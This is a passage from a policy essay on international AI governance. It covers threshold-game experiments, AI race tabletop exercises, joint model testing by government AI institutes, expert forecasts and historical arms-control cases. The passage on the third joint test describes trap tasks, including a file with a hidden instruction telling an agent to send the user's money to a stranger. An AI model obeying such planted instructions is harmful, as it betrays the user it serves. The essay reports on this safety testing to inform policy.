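In the simplest version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold, and the other two failed because one player in each gave much less than promised. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups gave too few to have any chance of reaching it, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance. With both the loss and the threshold uncertain, three groups had a chance, none higher than 20 percent. A computerised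 spinning wheel then set the unknown values, and all four groups that had a chance missed the threshold.

If the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each, the tenth can also give 15, which costs €6 and brings back €0.75, or give nothing and lose €15. Giving is clearly better, and it would still be better if the loss were only €10. This is why uncertainty about the damage did not discourage players from giving.

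Now suppose the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group. All ten players would be better off if everyone bought the expensive chips, but each does better by leaving the buying to the others.

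Players who did not know the threshold also made bigger promises. On average, they proposed a group total of 166 chips but contributed 77. When the threshold was known, the averages were 152 and 151. With the threshold unknown, 82 percent of players gave less than they had pledged, and their questionnaire answers suggest that they used proposals to encourage others to give. An ambitious joint declaration on AI may likewise be a poor guide to what its signatories will do, especially if none of them knows where the danger begins.

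### How much uncertainty is too much

A player gains from buying one more expensive chip if

X/R + b ≥ c

where X is the loss, R is the width of the range in which the threshold may lie, b is the €0.05 that each chip pays the player, and c is the chip's price. Rearranged, the condition is R ≤ X/(c − b), which for these amounts is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. If the range is narrower than that, players who expect the others to contribute have reason to do the same. If it is wider, each player has reason to hold back.

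*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with three ranges close to the dividing line. It compared 300 new players with 200 from the earlier experiment. The first and last rows below show the earlier results, and the formula gives the values in the second column.

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Average group total | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
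|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it completes the total | 151 | Eight safe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | Four safe, six with a 30 to 80 percent chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | None with a chance | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | None with a chance | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | One with a 7 percent chance | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply between the second and third rows, as the formula predicts. Each version had only ten groups, but the difference across the dividing line is too large to attribute to chance.

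The table suggests that better science may not produce cooperation gradually. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half, yet no group had a chance of avoiding disaster until the range was narrowed to 10, when every group did. A scientific panel on AI could therefore do excellent work for years without any visible effect on what states do.

The range of possible thresholds can be wider when the stakes are higher. If the loss in the game were €95 instead of €15, the formula would predict cooperation even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Governments that expected an enormous loss from an AI disaster could therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. But they also disagree about the loss, and people who think a disaster is unlikely have less reason to contribute. In an earlier game, missing a known target carried only a 10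 percent chance of a loss, and every group missed it.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the experiments since 2012 and reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

### From poker chips to AI

The players were students who decided for themselves, with no ministries, voters or companies to satisfy. They knew the exact odds, which nobody knows for AI. In a related experiment, uncertainty about the threshold was most harmful when players also did not know the probabilities.

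Players in the game also could not use the money they kept against each other, whereas a state that refuses to delay its AI may gain a military lead over states that delay theirs. Nobody could hide what they had contributed, because everyone saw the figures at the end. Contributions were added together, so a generous player could make up for one who gave little, but with AI, one developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can undo the restraint of all the others.

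Most of these differences make cooperation on AI harder than cooperation in the game, so the game's failures are more relevant to AI than its successes. One difference makes cooperation on AI easier, because governments meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other, while the students played for real only once.

Writing a precise number into a treaty doesn't solve the problem by itself. The 150-chip threshold worked because missing it cost every player €15. If states agree on a limit of, say, 100 hours on METR's time horizon, a model at 101 hours does not automatically hurt anyone, so the other states have to impose the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, which made joining worthwhile as long as enough others had joined. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to states with certified rules would work similarly.

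### Role-playing a race

In the tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising*, four teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the memories and notes of three people who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

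Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. No group is listed as coming from government, although three are listed only as "other".

Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects without knowing what the other teams will do, and it can keep its choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a final roll determines whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research and cooperation can improve the odds.

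Several patterns recurred across the games. Teams hacked each other to spy, and companies usually sided with their own government. Companies told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. Governments mostly reacted to problems instead of preparing for them. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader. The parties agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with considerable research capacity chose to cheat.

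In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew about the risks. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

The game does not show that real governments would always behave this way. The race is part of its premise, and the rules give teams something to win. A session lasts four or five hours on average, so players know that the end is near. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states keep a deal because they would lose its future benefits if they cheated. In the last turn of a game, no future benefits remain, so the incentive to cheat is strongest.

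Some apparent lessons follow from the games' rules. For example, the facilitators conclude that good outcomes require agreements with rigorous verification. But they made cheating harder when the teams had put more effort into verification, so the games could hardly have shown otherwise. The conclusion may well be true, but it needs evidence from other sources.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their own part in the results. Three of the paper's four authors were the games' facilitators. They helped design the game, decided what each action led to and discussed their games with one another. They had written reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the patterns rely on memory.

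The small number of games is another obstacle. If players had reached an agreement in five games and broken it in four, the true rate of cheating could be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent, even if those five games were a random sample of real negotiations. They were not, because the players chose to take part and the same three people ran every game. The facilitators also did not compare otherwise identical games with and without an inspection agency, so they could not isolate the agency's effect.

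Exercises are much better at finding ways a plan can fail, and one game may be enough to find one. If a company signs a treaty and secretly continues the forbidden research, the treaty's drafters need to know who would notice. If a new American president drops an agreement, as happened in several games after a change of party, they need to ask what would survive an election. Players can also expose connections that are hard to see in a written plan. In many games, one bloc led in research and the other in hacking, and the theft of research secrets in the last turn erased the research leader's advantage just when both sides were most nervous.

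Exercises with two-year turns can't test whether anyone would answer an incident channel at night. Cyber-defence drills come closer. SecurityWeek describes the 2026 Locked Shields exercise, in which sixteen multinational teams had to keep air defences, electronic voting and other systems running under attack. A drill for an AI incident channel could send officials in two capitals the same alarming test report and record how long they took to reach each other, what they asked and what they refused to say. The organisers could vary the hour, or how certain the report's findings were, and repeat the drill often enough to measure the effect of each change. The drill would not show whether a government would tell the truth about a real incident that embarrassed it.

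### The network of AI institutes

The government institutes that test AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, after that year's AI summit in Seoul. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

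The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 that included results for Swahili and Yoruba. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published record of an African role in that analysis.

The second test, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The language part covered English and nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) examines each separately. The institutes had already learned from these tests that small changes in method can greatly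 affect results.

Nine of the ten members, all but the United States, took part in the third test, published in July 2025. This time the institutes tested AI agents, and they said they were more interested in the method than in the scores. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on cybersecurity. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies the models only by letters.

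### What the third test found

For the first strand, Singapore tested two agents, a larger closed model and a smaller one with open weights, on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes several kinds of task. Some were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third kind, the agent had to notice a risk, such as a password in one of the tweets it was about to post.

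The agents did badly, behaving safely in about 40 percent of tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for the larger model and 35 percent for the smaller one. In the previous test, where models only answered questions, the best rates reached about 99 percent. The results of the two tests are not directly comparable because the models, topics and amount of data differed, but a model that refuses to describe a fraud may still help commit one when it has tools.

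These pass rates measure more than safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task. In tasks with unclear instructions, it also failed if it could not work the tools. A less capable agent could therefore look more dangerous than a more capable one. To separate lack of skill from unsafe behaviour, human reviewers also recorded whether an agent invented facts or contradicted itself.

With about 160 tasks in each language, chance alone could move a 40 percent pass rate by roughly 8 percentage points in either direction. Comparisons between languages are somewhat more precise than that because every language has the same tasks, but the slight overall advantage for English could still be due to chance.

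Scoring was a greater problem. Reading every step an agent takes is slow, so evaluators like to have another AI model do it. The institutes compared two such judges with human reviewers. One disagreed with the humans in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent, and in most languages the AI judges were more lenient. If all of the first judge's disagreements were passes that humans had marked as failures, an agent that humans passed 40 percent of the time would score 63 percent. Under a rule that allowed release at 50 percent, the model would be released only if the AI judge did the scoring.

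Adan and colleagues point out that the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya scored its results with tools that others had built. One of the judges came from a developer that claimed support only for English.

In the cybersecurity strand, institutes from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia tested two open models on puzzles from two public collections. They agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. Raising the "temperature", which makes answers more random, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. With double the token limit, the models solved almost no additional tasks.

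The two models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. They could have worked around the faults, so it is unclear how many of these tasks they would have solved without them. If a model failed 50 of 100 tasks and ran into a fault on 20 of those, its score without faults could have been between 50 and 70. Two honest governments could therefore report different capabilities for the same model if only one had repaired its test environment.

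These findings apply to two small sets of models, and stronger agents may respond differently. UK AISI warns that a token limit which made no difference here could hide the abilities of a more capable model. The institutes recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before running the full test and checking the records of failed attempts for faults.

### Taking part and being able to check

Agreement between institutes is more convincing if each has run the test itself. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of every member's part in all three exercises. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the European Union did so in the third. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs.

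Kenya's part nevertheless grew. In the second test, its researchers reviewed and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran the tasks. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya chose this arrangement or lacked an alternative. Canada was in a similar position, which suggests that money does not fully explain the arrangement.

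Adan and colleagues also studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. African teams that designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding or access to models had partial independence at most. This is partly true by definition, because the study defines independence to include the ability to run and repeat the test. The finding is still a useful warning for a forum that measures participation by counting countries, since a state that only translated the questions can assess whether the wording was fair but cannot confirm the score.

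Rivals would probably not accept this division of work. China would have little reason to trust a score produced entirely on British or American computers, and the United States would have little reason to trust one from Shanghai. Each would want to run the test itself, which requires access to the model, or to use a tester that both accept.

The published tests have also avoided the most sensitive material. Their tasks came mostly from public collections, and the questions from a joint test on growing pathogens could not be printed in an annex. In 2026 Canada's institute recommended disclosing an evaluation's purpose and method but keeping dangerous biological or cyber datasets secret. That would protect the questions but make it harder for outsiders to find faults like those the third test revealed.

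### 2026: guidance instead of a fourth test

Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published joint test after the third. The network's main product that year was its first guidance on best practice, which it completed around a meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose a benchmark, make results comparable and get the best performance out of a model, and which records they should keep. The members plan to address agents next.

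The guidance addresses problems that the joint tests exposed, and private evaluators can use it without waiting for government action. But a shared method is useful only if institutes that follow it get more similar results, and checking that would require another joint test. Models have also improved a great deal since July 2025.

The United States remains a member despite its absence from the third test. Its institute, CAISI, hosted the meeting in San Diego, and CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), said the institute would keep advocating both American interests and rigorous measurement in the network. These aims are compatible as long as members are discussing testing methods, but they could conflict if a joint test found a dangerous capability in an American model shortly before its release.

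### Motives, procedures and measurement

Each design could help test the thirty-day delay that a government might request after a worrying result:

| Design | What it tests | How it could test the delay | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold game | Motives | Let players gain by continuing while others wait, and vary how certain the danger is | Whether governments weigh gains and losses as the players do |
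| Crisis exercise | Procedures | Have officials receive a request, find the person with authority and arrange a second test | Whether they would act the same way with a real lead at stake |
| Joint model test | Measurement | Have two institutes test the same model separately before they compare scores | Whether either government would act on the result |

Measurement also affects motives. A government that is unsure where the danger begins, or how close a model is to that point, does not know how much room is left. Joint tests can reduce uncertainty about how close the model is. In the threshold games, however, even when uncertainty was greatly reduced, no group avoided disaster until the range of uncertainty fell below the dividing line. To know how precise its tests must be, the network would need estimates of what each state would lose from a delay and from a disaster, which an institute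 that tests models cannot supply.

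## What experts and citizens say when they are asked

Nobody can measure the damage from an AI disaster that has not happened, so a government weighing that damage against the downsides of a delay has to ask people for estimates. Researchers have collected thousands of estimates, which vary enormously, partly because experts disagree and partly because each survey covers a different event under different conditions.

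### When experts expect advanced AI

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the results of the fourth survey, from December 2024. The project emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. About 10 percent replied. The sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

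The respondents' combined estimate was a 50 percent chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was instead about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2098. These dates contradict each other, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. A forum that quoted only one of the dates could give a misleading impression of how soon the researchers expect full automation.

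The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and also surveys superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). To qualify, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

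A third forecast comes from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) concerns an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2042 |
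| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | The same | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures, Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | 60% by January 2030 |

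The dates in both forecasts are conditional. The institute's median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which brings the chance by 2050 down to about 40 percent. Interpolating between the published figures puts the chance at 50 percent around 2057. The AI Futures forecast leaves out any slowdown that governments impose, so it is useful for deciding whether to impose one but misleading as a prediction of what will happen.

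AI Futures shows its working, so one can see where the uncertainty comes from. One of its methods starts with uplift u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u − 1 doubles every d months, the time until uplift reaches the level u* of an automated coder is

T = d × log₂[(u* − 1)/(u − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, puts uplift at 2 today, the doubling time at 5 months and the final level at 20. These values put the automated coder 21 months away, in spring 2028. But he treats an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. The automated coder arrives in 2030 with the low figure and in autumn 2027 with the high one. The estimate of current uplift therefore shifts the forecast by two and a half years, and researchers can measure that uplift. A forum that paid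 for good measurements of it would narrow the forecasts more than one that held another debate about 2050.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts also asked how likely it is that advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18 percent, and the median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. A quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less, and a quarter said 25 percent or more. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything.

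Other surveys give very different numbers for other events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 5 percent by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1 and 2.4 percent. Both sets of figures come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of Bloomberg's report. In a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 experts from 37 countries judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe in the MIT study, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The two results are compatible because the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is about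 800 times as many deaths.

Critics also argue that the AI Impacts questions produce the alarm they measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed a doomer's perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four versions of the question got similar answers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates that year. These are good answers to the complaint about wording, but they do not show what people like Dietterich would have said. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of those invited responded, and 51 percent of respondents gave the extreme outcome at least a 10 percent chance. If none of the people who ignored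 the invitation agreed with them, the share among everyone invited would be about 5 percent. The true share is probably much higher, but the survey cannot rule out a figure that low.

Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, governments would still have to decide how fast AI should develop. When the AI Impacts respondents were asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent a slower one. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed national security professionals, including former American under secretaries and retired flag officers, about their tolerance for risk. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns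 for stricter limits on AI, supported the survey. Risk tolerance is still a good question for a forum, because governments can compare how much risk they would accept without agreeing on how large the risk is.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. Repeated revisions in one direction therefore suggest that researchers reacted too slowly to new evidence, but the samples changed between surveys, so the trend doesn't prove it.

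Evidence on a forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came sooner. The panel forecast METR's time horizon at a success rate of 80 percent instead of the usual 50. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

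The experts' forecast for 2026 was in line with METR's original estimate of the long-run trend, since growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. But they expected a marked slowdown in later years. At the same rate, the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, whereas the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and members of the public 2037.

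People with much shorter timelines have done reasonably well on near-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which half expected machines to surpass people by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is evidence that they can predict test scores over one year, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what happens to society afterwards.

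AI Futures graded its own scenario and found that progress was running at about 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. The scenario's political predictions were less accurate. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritises acquiring computing power by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. This error matters for negotiators because they need to predict governments at least as much as models. The group is also reassured that its three methods for estimating when the automated coder will arrive agree, but the same people chose the inputs to all three and acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views.

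### What structured elicitation adds

In an ordinary committee, a senior member who speaks first can sway the others, and a government's nominee may feel obliged to defend its position. Structured elicitation is a way of collecting judgments that reduces these pressures. The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Because the estimates are anonymous, an ambassador's adviser could change hers without the ambassador finding out. MIT ran three rounds in late 2025.

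Scoring adds a reason to be honest. A common rule, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between a forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who privately believes the chance is q but reports p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the report, so the best strategy is to report p = q. Exaggerating a danger to get attention loses points, as does playing it down to please a minister.

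Scoring forecasts works only for events that happen often enough. The two experts above put the chance of a disaster from a new model at 10 percent and 0.5 percent. Thirty such models would have to come out without a disaster before the record favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1, and no government would take that risk just to resolve the disagreement. Forecasters therefore have to earn their reputations on smaller questions, such as next year's test scores, and skill at those may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

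Elicitation also cannot force people to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated in spring 2023 how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the end, the worried group's median was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, and neither had moved much. The two groups also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Joint tests of such abilities are worth having for other reasons, but they will not reconcile these two groups.

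METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a smaller pilot that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about AI that speeds up AI research. Bengio and colleagues report that the experts saw a 20 percent chance that six years of progress would soon take only two, while the superforecasters saw an 8 percent chance. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Conditional questions suit a forum because they identify which observation should worry people who are calm today.

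Question design still needs care. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of each. A panellist certain that 30 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 30 percent, even if she thought rapid progress almost impossible. The institute corrected its report after readers objected (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

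The UN's scientific panel could run a Delphi survey of its members and publish the spread of their estimates beside the findings they agree on. Negotiators could also use a Delphi survey before choosing a trigger. If a laboratory wants to release a model that helps people grow pathogens, negotiators need to know how likely a rival company is to release an equally capable one within six months, because that determines how much time a delay would gain. Letting forecasts trigger restrictions directly would be riskier, because an expert who wanted a ban could inflate her estimate and might be willing to accept one bad score for accuracy.

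The time surveys take is a lesser obstacle. Panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In an emergency, a standing group could complete two short rounds overnight if its members already had permission to see the evidence.

### The submissions to the United Nations

Governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. The United Nations (2026) announced that the submissions came from every UN regional group during six months of consultations. The dialogue's programme had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, gaps in access to it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

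The announcement does not break the total down by country or type of sender, list what the senders asked for, or explain who summarised their requests. The themes are not reliable evidence of what the senders wanted, because the organisers could have chosen them without reading any submissions. The total therefore shows that many people wanted to be heard, but not that a majority of them supported any particular rule.

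A forum could make such an exercise traceable with little work. It could publish every submission with the sender's country and funding, group the requests, and state which ones it accepted and why it rejected the others. Five full-time readers dividing 1,500 submissions among them, at twenty minutes each, would finish in two and a half weeks.

The number of comments is a poor measure of support. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had generated over 7 million of them. Language models now make it easy to word each comment differently, so a forum would do better to count distinct arguments than comments.

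### What the public wants

Opinion polls show broad support for international rules. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters expected international law to be part of it. But the respondents came from online panels, which miss people without internet access. They could also support international law without accepting what it might require, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

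The public is also more pessimistic than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters. Yet the public expects slower technical progress, so its pessimism does not come from expecting more powerful AI.

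Deliberations give people time and information before they answer. In October 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for an online forum about chatbots. They read briefing materials, talked in small groups, questioned experts and completed the same questionnaire before and after. Most accepted chatbots that remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta, which develops chatbots, commissioned the forum. The agenda covered how chatbots should behave but not whether states should limit the models behind them.

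The closest precedent for a global citizens' assembly is the 2021 Global Assembly on climate. Its organisers drew 100 locations by lottery, weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates in each. A second lottery chose 100 members from these candidates to roughly match the world's population in age, sex and education. The members met online for about 68 hours with interpreters and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference. No government had promised to respond, and it is hard to find any effect on the negotiated text.

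Participation has had clearer effects where the organiser could act on the result or had promised an answer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an AI model. Anthropic later added one of the resulting principles, on respect for disability rights, to those for its Claude 3 models. Ireland's government had promised to respond in parliament to each recommendation of the citizens' assembly that discussed abortion, and a referendum followed in 2018. Both cases involved a single country and an organiser with the power to decide, and a forum of nearly 200 states does not have that power.

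### The case for asking widely

Outsiders know things that a committee of specialists does not. Speakers of Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, for example, are best placed to notice the AI judges' mistakes in the joint tests. When its scientific panel published its first report, the United Nations (2026) warned that governments rely on evidence that does not necessarily reflect local realities. A clinic or a bank far from any AI laboratory may also be the first to see a dangerous medical answer or a new kind of fraud. A permanent channel for reporting such problems would be far more useful than a yearly meeting.

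Wide participation can also correct a forum's agenda. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, while 46 percent were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. A forum that heard only from specialists in extreme risk could overlook concerns that most AI researchers share. But the ranking does not show which danger deserves the most money, because a less common worry may involve a much larger loss.

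The claim that consultation makes rules more legitimate is harder to test. People may accept a burdensome rule more readily if they helped make it, but a consultation that changes nothing could leave them more cynical. The benefit probably depends on whether someone has to respond to what they say.

The most serious objection to consulting citizens is that it is slow. Six months of consultation would be useless when a developer plans to release a dangerous model in three weeks. Another objection is secrecy, since instructions for growing a virus cannot be examined at a public meeting. Both objections apply to decisions about a particular model. They are much weaker against asking citizens beforehand how much risk they would accept and how long a delay should last, because neither question requires classified evidence.

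Limited expertise matters for some questions but hardly at all for others. Most citizens cannot judge whether a token limit has hidden a model's abilities. But the researchers who can judge this are split almost evenly over how fast AI should develop, and their training gives them no special authority to decide how much danger other people should face.

Capture, in which an organised interest takes control of the process, threatens open consultations most, because companies and campaigns can afford to write submissions and attend meetings. Choosing participants by lottery makes capture harder, though whoever pays for the assembly can still shape the questions and the briefing. A small expert body can also be captured, particularly when its members depend on AI companies for data or their next job. Rival states could reduce the risk by jointly approving the briefing and letting each side add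 a short dissent, but this works only for governments that would tolerate disagreeing publicly with their own citizens.

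## Historical cases of science-based cooperation

Surveys record what people expect governments to do about a danger. History adds what governments did when scientists brought them uncertain evidence. Five well-known cases concern nuclear tests, the climate, the ozone layer, atomic energy and biological weapons. Each raises the same four questions:

| Case | Who took part | What they could measure | How they stated uncertainty | What governments did |
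|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test detection, 1958 to 1959 | Scientists in national delegations | Seismic waves and other traces of explosions | Detection rates for a given size of explosion, then separate national views | Banned all tests except underground ones in 1963 |
| Nuclear test detection, 1976 to 1996 | Seismologists sent by their governments | Signals from a shared network, mostly of earthquakes | Results of joint trials | Adopted a complete test ban in 1996 |
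| Climate panel, since 1988 | Researchers write, and governments approve the summary | The climate, through published research | Fixed terms for likelihood and confidence | Signed treaties while emissions kept rising |
| Ozone treaty, since 1987 | Researchers, company engineers and officials | Gases in the air, and the cost of substitutes | Ranges and scenarios | Tightened the limits repeatedly |
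| Plan for atomic energy, 1946 | Diplomats with scientific advisers | Nothing inside a rival's territory | A general finding that control was feasible | Reached no agreement |
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1972 | Diplomats, with experts at some meetings | Very little, since states report on themselves | No common method | Banned the weapons without inspections |

### Listening for nuclear explosions

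By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had created public pressure for a ban. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and set up controls later, but the United States feared secret Soviet tests and wanted the controls first. In September 1957, the United States set off a small bomb, code-named Rainier, deep enough underground to contain all its radioactivity. A complete ban would now also have to cover explosions that left no trace in the air.

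President Eisenhower proposed that experts work out a control system for a nuclear test ban before the diplomats negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed to a meeting of experts a few weeks later. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the test-ban talks, Moscow saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while Washington wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

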